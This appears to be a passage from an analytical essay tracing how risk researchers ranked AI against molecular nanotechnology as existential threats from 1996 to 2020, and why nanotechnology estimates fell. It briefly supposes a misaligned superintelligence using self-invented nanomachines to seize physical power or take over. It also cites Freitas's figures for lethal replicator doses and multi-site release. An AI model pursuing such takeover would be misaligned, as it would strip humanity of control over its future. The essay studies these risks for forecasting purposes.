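All the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. Treder and Phoenix spoke there about an arms race in molecular manufacturing, so some respondents had probably just heard the case for worrying about nanotechnology. Chemists might well have given much lower figures for nanotechnology, and computer scientists might have done the same for AI.

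The participants' advice to policy-makers does not separate the two technologies either. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least fewer warheads, and many wanted better defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They disagreed about nanotechnology, AI, and drugs or devices that improve thinking. Some opposed funding this work, while others wanted crash programmes to put the technologies in the right hands and use them against other risks. Bostrom had recommended something close to the second approach for superintelligence in 2002.

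Despite all this, the survey is the best evidence for 2008. It asked the same people the same question about both technologies, on the same occasion and with the same deadline, which few later sources did.

### Bostrom in 2013 and 2014

Five years after the conference, Bostrom still did not rank the three technologies. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he wrote that some advanced forms of biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence appeared to pose significant existential risks. He reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk for the century at 10 to 20 per cent, which fits the survey's 19 per cent.

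The paper's new scheme gave AI a kind of failure of its own, as the shrieks had done in 2002, but gave nanotechnology none. Bostrom now divided existential disasters into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches the height of its technological powers but in a way that wastes nearly all of their value. His example of wealth put to no good use was a future in which machines that are not conscious replace us, the outcome that had troubled Leslie. Advanced nanotechnology appeared only as one of the abilities a mature civilisation would have, along with colonising space and enhancing human biology.

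Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. In a critical review, Ben Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher with his own company, summarised it as arguing that advanced AI is potentially a major existential risk and that governments should regulate its development heavily, perhaps restricting it to a small group of approved researchers. In 2002 Bostrom had reserved his most drastic proposals, including the use of force, for nanotechnology.

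By then Bostrom was clearly giving AI more attention than nanotechnology. In 2002 he had written three sentences about badly programmed superintelligence, and now he had written a book about superintelligence. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of him, the intelligence explosion is central to his concern that humanity may engineer its own extinction. But a book about one danger does not compare it with another, and an author may choose a subject because others have neglected it or because he has something new to say.

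Some of Bostrom's colleagues disagreed. According to the Wikipedia article on his book *Superintelligence*, they thought nuclear war was a greater threat than superintelligence, as was the prospect of weapons based on nanotechnology or biotechnology. So the ranking was still unsettled in the middle of the decade, even among people who worked with him.

### Sandberg's five threats, 2014

Anders Sandberg, who had run the 2008 survey with Bostrom, published his own list in May 2014. *The five biggest threats to human existence* (Sandberg, 2014) put nuclear war first, an engineered pandemic second, superintelligence third, nanotechnology fourth and "unknown unknowns" fifth.

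AI is one place above nanotechnology on Sandberg's list, but the numbering may not mean much. He called nuclear war the biggest threat, did not explain the order of the rest, and warned that the list was not final. He also wrote that we cannot judge the likelihood of existential risk from future nanotechnology, and that superintelligence was the danger on his list "most likely to either be massive or just a mirage". These views make it hard to draw a firm ranking from the list. They are also relevant to the 2008 medians, because Sandberg helped to publish a 5 per cent figure for nanotechnology weapons but did not think anybody could work out such a figure.

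Sandberg did have some numbers for nuclear war. If a crisis as serious as the Cuban one happens every 69 years and has a one in three chance of leading to war, the risk is about one in 200 a year. Over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100 that is roughly 36 per cent, not far from the 30 per cent that the conference participants had given for a nuclear war with a million deaths. They had put extinction from nuclear war at only 1 per cent. Sandberg agreed that the direct deaths would not end humanity. He worried about nuclear winter, and thought scientists had no good way to estimate how the soot would behave. He therefore seems to have ranked nuclear war first more for how likely and how well understood it is than for how likely it is to kill everybody. If he ordered the whole list this way, third and fourth place are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

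Sandberg's account of nanotechnology also differed in emphasis from the early surveys. He dismissed grey goo because someone would have to design it cleverly for that purpose, and he thought a maniac would find easier ways to do harm. He saw the main risk as cheap, fast production of weapons, including "smart poison" that seeks out its victims and swarms of tiny surveillance robots that keep a population obedient. The danger from the robots would be lasting tyranny more than extinction.

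### The "12 Risks" figures, 2015

The next figures for both technologies came in February 2015 from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation. In *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) aimed to give two probabilities for each danger, in most cases over the next hundred years, and marked a figure as unavailable where they had found no estimate to use. One is the probability of an "infinite impact", in which all human life ends, or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The other is the probability of reaching an "infinite threshold", a lesser disaster that could start a chain of events leading to an infinite impact.

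The estimates for nanotechnology were 0.8 per cent for the threshold and 0.01 per cent for an infinite impact, while those for AI were 0 to 10 per cent for both. The two AI ranges are the same because most experts assumed that an AI powerful enough to cause the lesser disaster could also cause the greater one. This matches the pattern in the 2008 survey. For nanotechnology, only about one in eighty threshold disasters would end in an infinite impact.

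Pamlin and Armstrong described the AI estimates as guesses by interested experts, most of them from a small group that included many enthusiasts, and called AI the risk about which least is known. On nanotechnology, they thought at least one proposed route to precise atomic manufacturing would very probably work, but were very uncertain which one or what it would produce. They considered new weapons and new materials far more likely to cause trouble than grey goo.

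Because AI's range starts at zero, AI does not strictly rank above any other risk. On the threshold measure, nanotechnology's 0.8 per cent falls within AI's range, so a reader who trusts the lower end could rank nanotechnology above AI. The ranking is much firmer on infinite impact. There, AI would fall below nanotechnology only in the lowest thousandth of its range, and the middle of that range is 500 times nanotechnology's figure.

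Expert estimates of the risk from nanotechnology fell from 5 per cent in 2008 to 0.01 per cent in 2015, but the figures for other dangers fell almost as far. The drop alone therefore does not show that experts had come to see nanotechnology as much less dangerous.

| Danger | Extinction by 2100, 2008 survey | Infinite impact within 100 years, 2015 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology (weapons only in 2008) | 5% | 0.01% | 500 times |
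| Engineered disease | 2% | 0.01% | 200 times |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 200 times |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 500 times |
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | None at the middle of the range |

An infinite impact is a broader category than extinction, so the 2015 figures should have been higher if nothing else had changed. Since they are hundreds of times lower for everything except AI, most of the fall probably comes from the method. Pamlin and Armstrong judged the other four dangers more strictly than the conference had, but for AI they repeated the range that enthusiasts had supplied. The estimated risk from nanotechnology fell relative to nuclear war and engineered disease, but only by a factor of two and a half. The large gap between nanotechnology and AI in 2015 comes mainly from the lenient treatment of AI.

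Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the twelve dangers, was more worried about AI than the chapter's published range suggests. In an interview the year before, he put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at between a third and a half, though he said his estimate fluctuated a lot.

### Ord's estimates, 2020

That interview is one of the entries in a public database of estimates that Aird (2020) compiled for people working on existential risk. He also recorded the figures in *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that came out the same year. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six. He gave these figures for the dangers that people create:

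- AI whose goals do not match ours: about 10 per cent
- engineered pandemics: about 3 per cent
- unforeseen dangers: about 3 per cent
- other dangers, including nanotechnology: about 2 per cent
- nuclear war: about 0.1 per cent
- climate change: about 0.1 per cent

Nanotechnology no longer has its own estimate. Ord groups it with other risks and gives the whole group 2 per cent, so he must have thought AI at least five times as dangerous. He wrote that his numbers were meant only to show the right order of magnitude, so a fivefold gap is close to the smallest that readers should take seriously. If nanotechnology made up only a quarter of the group's risk, the gap would be twentyfold.

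Ord explained that his 10 per cent was the product of two estimates. He thought there was about an even chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20 per cent chance that we would then lose control of our future. Aird has a separate sheet for conditional estimates like the second, which assume that the technology exists or the event happens. It has four entries for AI and none for nanotechnology.

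His main sheet shows the same imbalance, with nine estimates for AI, from 0.05 per cent to 50 per cent, and four for nanotechnology. Two of those four come from the 2008 survey, one is Pamlin and Armstrong's, and the last is Ord's, for a category shared with other risks, so Aird found only one estimate after 2008 for nanotechnology on its own. Researchers had also surveyed AI specialists about the dangers of their field, and in one survey the median answer for an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5 per cent. The database has no such survey of chemists or engineers about molecular manufacturing. These differences reflect how much attention each danger received, and a danger that nobody estimates may still be large.

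At the low end of the AI range, James Fodor, in a published reply to Ord, put existential risk from AI over the coming century at 0.05 per cent, although his figure covers only one way in which AI might go wrong. The database has no figure from Fodor for nanotechnology. A reader who accepts his estimate and Ord's 2 per cent could rank nanotechnology above AI, depending on how much of the 2 per cent is for nanotechnology.

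### The comparisons from 1996 to 2020

| Year | Source | Sense of the ranking | Comparison | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Leslie | Nearness | Computers a danger in the near future; grey goo two or three centuries away | AI |
| 2002 | Bostrom | Likelihood of extinction | Nanotechnological attack first, superintelligence fourth, grey goo sixth | Nanotechnology |
| 2003 | Rees | Attention | Grey goo discussed as a remote risk; superintelligence given much less room | Nanotechnology |
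| 2004 | Posner | Attention | Both behind four other dangers | Level |
| July 2008 | Bostrom, quoted by Patterson | Nearness | Both named after the near-term dangers | Level |
| 2008 | Bostrom and Ćirković | Attention | AI arguably the main long-term challenge; nanotechnology possibly extremely severe | AI |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Likelihood and severity together | Greater-than-human intelligence probably the most dangerous risk of all | AI |
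| July 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Likelihood of extinction | 5% each, plus 0.5% for nanotechnology accidents | Level |
| July 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Likelihood of a billion deaths | 10% for nanotechnology weapons, 5% for AI | Nanotechnology |
| July 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Severity, if a billion people die | Extinction practically certain with AI, an even chance with nanotechnology weapons | AI |
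| 2013 | Bostrom | None stated | Named together with biotechnology | No ranking |
| 2014 | Bostrom, in his book | Attention | A whole book on superintelligence | AI |
| 2014 | Sandberg | Unclear | Superintelligence third, nanotechnology fourth | AI, narrowly |
| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | Likelihood of a threshold disaster | 0–10% for AI, 0.8% for nanotechnology | Probably AI |
| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | Likelihood of infinite impact | 0–10% for AI, 0.01% for nanotechnology | AI |
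| 2018 | Rees | Attention | A section on AI and robotics, none on nanotechnology | AI |
| 2020 | Ord, as recorded by Aird | Likelihood of existential catastrophe | About 10% for AI; nanotechnology part of a 2% category | AI |

The table gives a different date for each sense of "ranked above". AI was ranked as nearer than nanotechnology from the start, in Leslie's book. Bostrom's 2008 interview does not reverse this order, because he was only distinguishing both technologies from more immediate threats. But at about the same time, Treder and Phoenix described molecular manufacturing as a near-future development, so people who worked on nanotechnology would have disputed Leslie's order.

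By July 2008, AI ranked above nanotechnology in severity, as conference participants' answers implied that an AI disaster that killed at least a billion people would kill everyone.

Most people rank existential risks by the likelihood of extinction, and by that measure AI moved ahead later. Nanotechnology ranked first in 2002, the two were level in 2008, and AI was ahead in 2015 and 2020. AI therefore overtook nanotechnology between July 2008 and February 2015, and the table doesn't narrow the date much further. Bostrom gave no ranking in 2013. Sandberg's 2014 ranking leans towards AI but may not be about extinction, and some of Bostrom's colleagues were still ranking nanotechnological weapons above superintelligence.

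Attention shifted from nanotechnology to AI over roughly the same years. The editors of the 2008 volume leaned towards ranking AI as the greater risk, and by 2014 that preference had become obvious. Rees followed less enthusiastically. He left nanotechnology out of his later book but never became very worried about superintelligence.

### Where the figures do not match

We can compare AI with nanotechnology within any one source, but comparing across sources is much riskier. Differences in what the estimates cover matter more than the deadlines, which are only a small problem because 2100 in the survey and 2120 in Ord's book are both about a century after the time of writing.

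The 2008 conference survey estimated the risk of human extinction. Pamlin and Armstrong added permanent collapse, and Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which people survive but lose control of what happens to them. Each definition is broader than the last, and the broadening adds more to the risk from AI than to the risk from nanotechnology. A superintelligence that takes over without killing everybody counts towards Ord's 10 per cent but not the survey's 5 per cent. Most of the nanotechnology disasters in the early surveys end in mass death, so they would already have counted in 2008, although a tyranny that used Sandberg's tiny robots to watch everybody would not.

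AI might therefore have ranked above nanotechnology in 2008 if the organisers had asked about existential catastrophe. It might also have ranked higher on that measure in 2002, when Bostrom placed superintelligence fourth among extinction risks but linked most of his shrieks to it. AI could have overtaken nanotechnology several years earlier for existential risk in the full sense than for extinction, but there are no figures to settle this.

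The sources are also less independent than they look. Sandberg, Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Ord and Sandberg contributed to Pamlin and Armstrong's project. Aird warned that many of the estimators in his database had probably seen one another's numbers. The table from 2008 onwards therefore largely records opinion at one institute and among readers of its work. Opinion in that group did shift, but the four sources agreeing that AI had moved ahead should not count as four separate confirmations.

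With those caveats, the estimates for AI changed surprisingly little over twelve years, from 5 per cent in 2008 to a range centred on 5 per cent in 2015 and 10 per cent in 2020. Part of the increase comes from the wider definition. The estimate for nanotechnology equalled AI's in 2008 but had fallen to some part of 2 per cent by 2020, although the wider definition should have raised it too. In these estimates, AI moved ahead mostly because people came to think nanotechnology less dangerous, or stopped thinking about it.

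## Why nanotechnology fell behind

Estimates of the risk from nanotechnology fell between 2008 and 2015, while estimates of the risk from AI hardly moved. Five plausible reasons are that grey goo lost its credibility, chemists doubted that assemblers could work, AI advanced while assemblers did not, theorists came to see nanotechnology as something a superintelligence would invent, and hardly anybody funded work on the subject. Most of these developments began well before 2008, when the conference participants in Oxford still thought nanotechnology weapons as likely as superintelligence to cause extinction. A good explanation has to account for that delay and for the fall in the weapons estimate, since accidents had never contributed much to the total.

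### The retreat from grey goo

Drexler's doubling calculation assumed unlimited food and energy. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000), a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out what would happen without that assumption. He estimated that the smallest machine able to eat any living thing would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. With nothing to slow it down, one such machine would convert the biosphere into copies of itself in about two hours.

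Freitas then looked for things that would slow the replicators down. Drifting on the wind at ten metres a second, they would need more than three weeks to travel from a single starting point to the far side of the world. They might also run short of some elements. The diamond-like parts that engineers had designed on paper contained up to 8 per cent sulphur, compared with about 0.2 per cent in the human body, so a replicator might copy itself up to 41 times more slowly while it gathered sulphur. Different materials might avoid much of that delay.

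Freitas relied most on the limit that waste heat would place on the replicators' speed. Turning living matter into machines releases energy, and he assumed 100 megajoules for every kilogram built. If replicators converted the last half of the biosphere in a single round of 100 seconds, they would give off more than ten thousand times the power that the Earth receives from the Sun and would burn the matter they were feeding on, so they would have to slow down. If they kept the average surface temperature at 27°C, the last seventeen doublings would take about seven months. If they warmed the planet by only 4°C, which Freitas took to be about the least that climate scientists would notice immediately, the whole process would take about twenty months. He concluded that there would be time to detect the replicators and stop them.

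In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, an email to a discussion list, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for the hard numbers but rejected his conclusion. The twenty-month figure assumes that the replicators try to stay unnoticed until they have eaten everything. Finney thought this absurd because people would notice the loss of New York. The seven-month figure depends on how much energy the machines waste. Even green plants waste less than 100 megajoules per kilogram, and the time shrinks in proportion to the waste.

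| Energy wasted per kilogram built | Who or what achieves it | Time for the last seventeen doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | Freitas's assumption for early designs | 7 months |
| 38 megajoules | Plants, per kilogram of carbon | about 3 months |
| 10 megajoules | Finney's more efficient replicator | 3 weeks |
| 0.1 megajoules | The lowest figure Drexler thought possible in theory | under 6 hours |

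Finney also thought that Freitas's account made the defenders far more capable than the attackers. The defenders could inspect every cell on Earth except bacteria once a year, which would take about 10²¹ robots, while the attackers were less efficient than grass. Finney expected that grey goo could have "wiped out the world ten times over" before anybody could build such a shield. He suspected that the Foresight Institute was playing down the danger for political reasons.

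In 2004, Drexler and Phoenix made a different argument, which does not depend on heat. They argued that factories with fixed parts could make things more simply and efficiently than free-living replicators. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, concluded that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require, and called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He regretted giving it such a catchy name. He thought that if he had described factories from the start, people might have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of a swarm.

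Phoenix explained why such a factory could not turn into grey goo by accident. His *Worse Than Gray Goo* (Kurzweil Library, 2004) lists what a free-living replicator would need: a metabolism, a fabricator, a computer holding its full blueprints and a shell to interact with its surroundings, all at a tiny size. No single fault could give a desktop machine all of these. This is a strong argument against accidental grey goo, but somebody might still build a replicator deliberately because it is destructive. Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually.

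### Why deliberate weapons survived the retreat

The case against grey goo does little to rule out deliberate attack, which Bostrom had ranked first in 2002. Freitas's limits restrain accidents much more than attacks, because an accident starts in one place, while an attacker could release replicators at a million sites about 20 kilometres apart. On Freitas's figures, they could then cover the world in 40 minutes instead of three weeks.

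An attacker also would not need to consume the biosphere to kill everyone. Freitas considered machines that multiply quietly, then switch from copying themselves to killing. He calculated that about 40 grams inside a person could kill in one second. By the same formula, about a seventh of a gram could kill in a day. For eight billion people that comes to little more than a thousand tonnes, far below the roughly 50 million tonnes at which waste heat would begin to slow the replicators. Getting the machines into everybody would be hard, but waste heat would not prevent the attack. As a defence, Freitas proposed putting a hundred billion monitoring robots in every human body.

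Many of the weapons that worried people would not copy themselves. Phoenix feared arms races with weapons that would act faster than grey goo and be easier to control, which would make them easier to justify using. In a May 2000 email about Freitas's paper, Yudkowsky expected the first military uses to be fighter aircraft built from diamond-like material, followed by mass launches of nuclear weapons grown in vats. He wrote that even if Freitas was right in every detail, it would not follow that a safe path to nanotechnology existed.

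Concern about grey goo also faded too early to explain the change. Freitas published two years before Bostrom, who already ranked grey goo only sixth. In the 2008 survey, removing accidents would have reduced nanotechnology's total by only about a tenth.

Drexler's retreat from grey goo may explain more about writers outside the Foresight circle. Leslie and Rees wrote mainly about grey goo when they discussed nanotechnology, and a reader who knew only of that danger had little reason to fear nanotechnology once Drexler had disowned it. Rees included grey goo in his 2003 book but not in his 2008 foreword, which fits this explanation, though the timing is only suggestive.

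### Whether assemblers could work

Doubts about feasibility apply to weapons as well as accidents, since both depend on the technology being possible. The most prominent doubter was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. According to the subheading of his 2001 *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

Smalley had two objections. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that a machine would have to hold many atoms in place at once to control a chemical reaction, and fingers made of atoms would be too thick to fit around it. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that both are objections to building things by pressing molecules into place, not to self-copying, so if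 Smalley was right, a desktop nanofactory would be as impossible as grey goo.

Drexler replied in an open letter, published by the Foresight Institute, that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need such fingers, and that they would hold whole reactive molecules rather than separate atoms. The trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed a longer exchange in December 2003, in which Smalley argued that controlled chemistry of this kind needs water. That would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to use. Six months later, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote to the magazine that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim about water.

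Ribosomes show that a programmed machine can build with molecular precision, but not that one can do so in dry conditions, with diamond-like materials, at a million operations a second. The disagreement is therefore over whether soft machines made of protein or DNA could build the hard ones that Drexler's performance figures assume. Drexler thought they could. Open Philanthropy also interviewed Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, who found it completely unclear how to make that transition but could not rule it out on technical grounds. Another physicist, Philip Moriarty, thought the method would work only for a limited range of materials.

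Two official reviews in the 2000s left the question open, though the first was much more dismissive. The Royal Society reported in 2004 that it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed work that such machines were possible. It gave the subject only two pages and drew on the dispute with Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. The US National Academy of Sciences gave the subject four pages in 2006. It identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not think the calculations could reliably predict what future manufacturing systems would do, and it recommended funding experiments. In 2015, Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

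These reviews, like the exchange with Smalley, preceded the Oxford conference, whose participants still took nanotechnology weapons seriously. The participants may not have known of the doubts, or may already have allowed for them. Doubt could also have grown later, as the years passed without an assembler, but that effect should be small. Suppose that someone in 1986 gave assemblers a 50 per cent chance of never working and a 50 per cent chance of arriving within fifty years, with each year equally likely. If none had appeared, the probability that they would still arrive would fall to 36 per cent by 2008 and 30 per cent by 2015. The estimates fell much further, even after allowing for the stricter method used in 2015.

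Atomically precise manufacturing does not exist in 2026. Chemists can make molecules with moving parts, work that won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and scanning tunnelling microscopes can place individual atoms. But nobody has announced a programmable machine that builds everyday objects to atomic precision, let alone one that builds copies of itself. A microscope that placed one atom a second would take more than 10¹⁸ years to build a kilogram of diamond. Drexler proposed making a kilogram in under three hours, with devices that each perform a million operations a second. If each operation placed one atom, he would need about five million billion devices working at once.

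This lack of progress does not refute Drexler's forecast, because neither of its conditions was met. He and Phoenix had told Open Philanthropy that dangerous or transformative versions of the technology might be possible within a decade if there was substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Moriarty, Jones and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone expected such versions to take longer.

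### AI advanced and assemblers did not

AI researchers, by contrast, produced results that anyone could see. In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 a program beat one of the world's best Go players, and by the early 2020s programs could write fluent prose and working code.

The first of these results came at about the right time to affect the estimates of 2015, but progress in AI should have raised the estimates for AI. Those stayed around 5 per cent, while nanotechnology's fell. In 2008, four years before the image contest, Bostrom and Ćirković had already called AI arguably the main long-term challenge. Progress in AI is a better explanation of why the new order has lasted than of why it arose. By the time Ord published his estimates in 2020, readers could try AI programs and see them improve, while nanotechnology offered nothing comparable.

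AI also had a commercial advantage. A program that recognises pictures slightly better than last year's can be sold, and the profits pay for the next one, whereas a half-finished assembler may have no customers. Phoenix thought that many more people would work on assemblers once there was a consensus that they were feasible, and that a group publicly claiming to have a credible way to build them could speed up development substantially.

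Drexler blamed the slow progress toward assemblers on misunderstandings and the lack of an agreed plan, whereas Jones thought the science was hard. Slow progress is a reason to lower estimates of the risk if Jones is right, but if Drexler is right, it shows only that few people have tried, which a government with enough money could change quickly.

### Nanotechnology as an AI's invention

Nanotechnology could also lose its place on a list of risks even if nobody thought it had become less dangerous. In Yudkowsky's account, an AI invents nanomachines and uses them to gain physical power. Someone who accepts this account may treat nanotechnology as one of several weapons an AI could use, and count the deaths under AI.

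Suppose a forecaster gives nanotechnology weapons a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, then decides that in four cases out of five a superintelligence would develop the technology before people did. The danger from a superintelligence with bad goals is already counted under AI, and one with good goals would probably build defences first. The entry for nanotechnology therefore falls to 1 per cent, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about replicators.

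If nanotechnology arrived first and nanocomputers made a badly designed AI possible, most surveys would still list the resulting catastrophe under AI. Umbrello and Baum explain that nanotechnology would provide faster computers, which could let an AI improve itself more quickly and leave people less time to train it to behave well. Goertzel concluded that advanced AI should come as early as possible relative to nanotechnology and 3D printing.

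AI has brought some progress on the soft route to assemblers. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to its developers and to a pioneer of protein design. This makes it more plausible that AI would help to invent nanotechnology, but it is also a reason to doubt short timetables. Yudkowsky had guessed that an AI might need about a week to get from understanding protein folding to nanotechnology. AlphaFold is not a superintelligence, so it does not test his guess, but it shows that predicting protein shapes is far from enough to produce nanotechnology.

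The premises of the absorption argument were available before 2008, in Bostrom's 2002 paper and the draft of Yudkowsky's chapter. They would lower someone's estimate of the risk from nanotechnology only if that person also expected AI to come first. That expectation may have become more common at the Future of Humanity Institute between 2008 and 2015, but it is hard to show that any particular author lowered an estimate for this reason.

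The argument also does not account for a state that uses an obedient AI to design nanotechnological weapons and then starts a war with them. Ord's 10 per cent would not include this war, because it covers only AI whose goals do not match ours, and this AI would be doing what its owners wanted. A forecaster who had moved most nanotechnological disasters to the AI entry would not count the war under nanotechnology either. A list could therefore omit the risk Bostrom ranked first in 2002, even though both entries seem to cover it.

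### Money and institutions

Funding for nanotechnology grew enormously after 2000, but almost none of it went to Drexler's version, atomically precise manufacturing. The 2015 US federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a government research programme. Phoenix estimated that spending on atomically precise manufacturing was about $1 million a year, unless there was secret work. Jones thought about £10 million a year for ten years would be enough to make progress.

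Phoenix said that scientists working on the idea had begun to face career limitations in the mid-1990s. He blamed scepticism about feasibility, and also the leaders of the nanotechnology industry, who worried that talk of danger would lead policy-makers to cut funding for the whole field. The Foresight Institute accused Smalley of the same motive. Both accusers had an interest in the dispute, but C&EN also reported that Smalley thought speculation about the dangers threatened public support. This does not make his chemistry wrong, but it suggests that the alarm over grey goo helped to turn scientists against the whole idea. Drexler made this complaint in 2004, blaming the alarm for "false scientific denials of the original concepts".

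Policy discussion moved to nanoparticles. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* described their effects on health and the environment as the one issue on which a broad consensus was forming, and called it "low-hanging fruit". Some ethicists went further and argued that attention to Drexler's machines distracted from real products. In 2018, Umbrello and Baum found that most writing on the effects of atomically precise manufacturing was more than ten years old, with Drexler's 2013 book a notable exception.

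This silence fits the dates better than any other explanation. The literature thinned out around the time of the Oxford conference, and the estimates fell over the next few years. Some of its writers kept studying dangerous technology. Yudkowsky signed his 2000 email as a senior associate of the Foresight Institute and later worked on AI, and Bostrom and Drexler also turned to superintelligence. Doubt about feasibility probably kept new people from replacing them, and the absorption argument gave those who left nanotechnology a reason to think they were still working on the larger part of the problem.

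The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix and Treder had represented in the 2008 volume, was small even for this field. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had no figures for its income. The Foresight Institute had taken in about $814,000 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing about $2,200. Phoenix was still the Center's research director in 2014. By then he had reversed his view of who should develop the technology. He preferred a public community of hobbyists and academics, because a secret government programme might give one country a sudden military lead.

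Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, called its 2015 review a shallow investigation. It rested mainly on conversations with five people, and its author, Nick Beckstead, had worked with Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute. The review did not announce a decision against funding, but it gave several reasons for hesitation:

- There was no agreement on whether the technology was feasible, and policy research might have little effect without one.
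- Faster progress might do more harm than good.
- The technology did not yet pose a significant risk, and most of those interviewed thought its dangerous forms were more than a decade away.
- Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making it safe, whereas two organisations had already proposed one for AI.

The last reason probably mattered a lot in practice. In 2015, a foundation that wanted to reduce the risk from AI could pay people to work through an existing list of problems, but for nanotechnology it would first have had to pay someone to write the list. Drexler's main suggestion was that designers could restrict nanofactories to a limited range of products that excluded weapons, which does not help if a state builds its own factory.

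The review came out in June 2015, four months after Pamlin and Armstrong's figures, so it can't have caused the fall. But Beckstead was at the Future of Humanity Institute when he interviewed Phoenix in August 2014, and Armstrong worked there too, so the review's doubts may already have been circulating among the people who produced the estimates. The review probably mattered more by discouraging others from returning to the subject. The foundation thought policy work should wait for a consensus on feasibility, but that consensus was unlikely to form without money for the research.

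### The case that nanotechnology is now neglected

Umbrello and Baum argued in 2018 that atomically precise manufacturing deserved attention even though it might never work. They thought ribosomes and microscopes that can move atoms made it less speculative than critics claimed. They also cited the philosopher Rebecca Roache, who argued that a field is easier to govern while it is small, before careers and institutions depend on it. She also argued that an unlikely technology can still matter if its consequences would be large enough.

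Their own assessment was more favourable to nanotechnology than the early surveys. They wrote its total value as a sum, V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X, with terms for material wealth, the environment, military affairs, non-military surveillance, AI, space travel and everything else. They judged whether each term was likely to be positive or negative, without estimating its size. The environment was perhaps the largest positive term, because cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might largely solve climate change. The AI term was negative because AI could improve itself faster. They tentatively concluded that the technology would be beneficial overall.

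They answered fears about war like those of Gubrud and Phoenix. Only ten of about two hundred countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. Armies increasingly want precise weapons. Nanotechnology could make these cheaper, which might persuade nuclear states to disarm. They worried more about terrorists and rogue states, but thought better sensors might help catch them.

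The nuclear comparison is weak, because few countries could build a bomb even if they wanted one, whereas Bostrom argues that assemblers would be within reach of many more. A list of existential risks should also count a technology's benefits only if they reduce other existential risks, as nuclear disarmament might. Cheaper solar power would be a benefit, but it would not make a war that killed everybody any less final.

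Umbrello and Baum also replied to the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book for developing AI first. The argument relies on the assumption that nanotechnology would be harmful unless an AI guided it, which they thought nobody should make without an analysis like theirs. Early nanotechnology might even reduce the danger from AI, because it could improve surveillance and help find groups that were developing AI carelessly, though this would reduce privacy.

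Snodin and a few others in the effective altruism movement have since called for strategy research on when the technology might arrive, who might control it and how to prepare for it. One reply is that little would be lost by waiting, because the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer of the field would be extremely unlikely to miss the approach of dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed them in secret. Phoenix considered secret development a real possibility. He thought a government could do it in as little as ten years without hiring the famous scientists whose silence would give it away.

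Research could also make matters worse. Drexler believed that doubt about feasibility was holding the field back. If he was right, a study proving that assemblers were possible would hasten the danger it was meant to prepare for. Strategy researchers could reduce this problem by studying treaties and warning signs instead of chemistry, but they would still need some estimate of feasibility to know whether the work was worthwhile.

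Marblestone suggested instead monitoring the science and reassessing the risks periodically, which would take few people and would not speed up the technology's development. This would work only if the warning came early enough to act on, and the estimates of ten years or more were based on human researchers doing the work. If AI made research ten times faster, as in the earlier example, Phoenix's ten-year programme would take one year. Someone who expects powerful AI soon therefore has a reason to leave nanotechnology to the AI, but also a reason to doubt there would be time to prepare once the first signs appeared.
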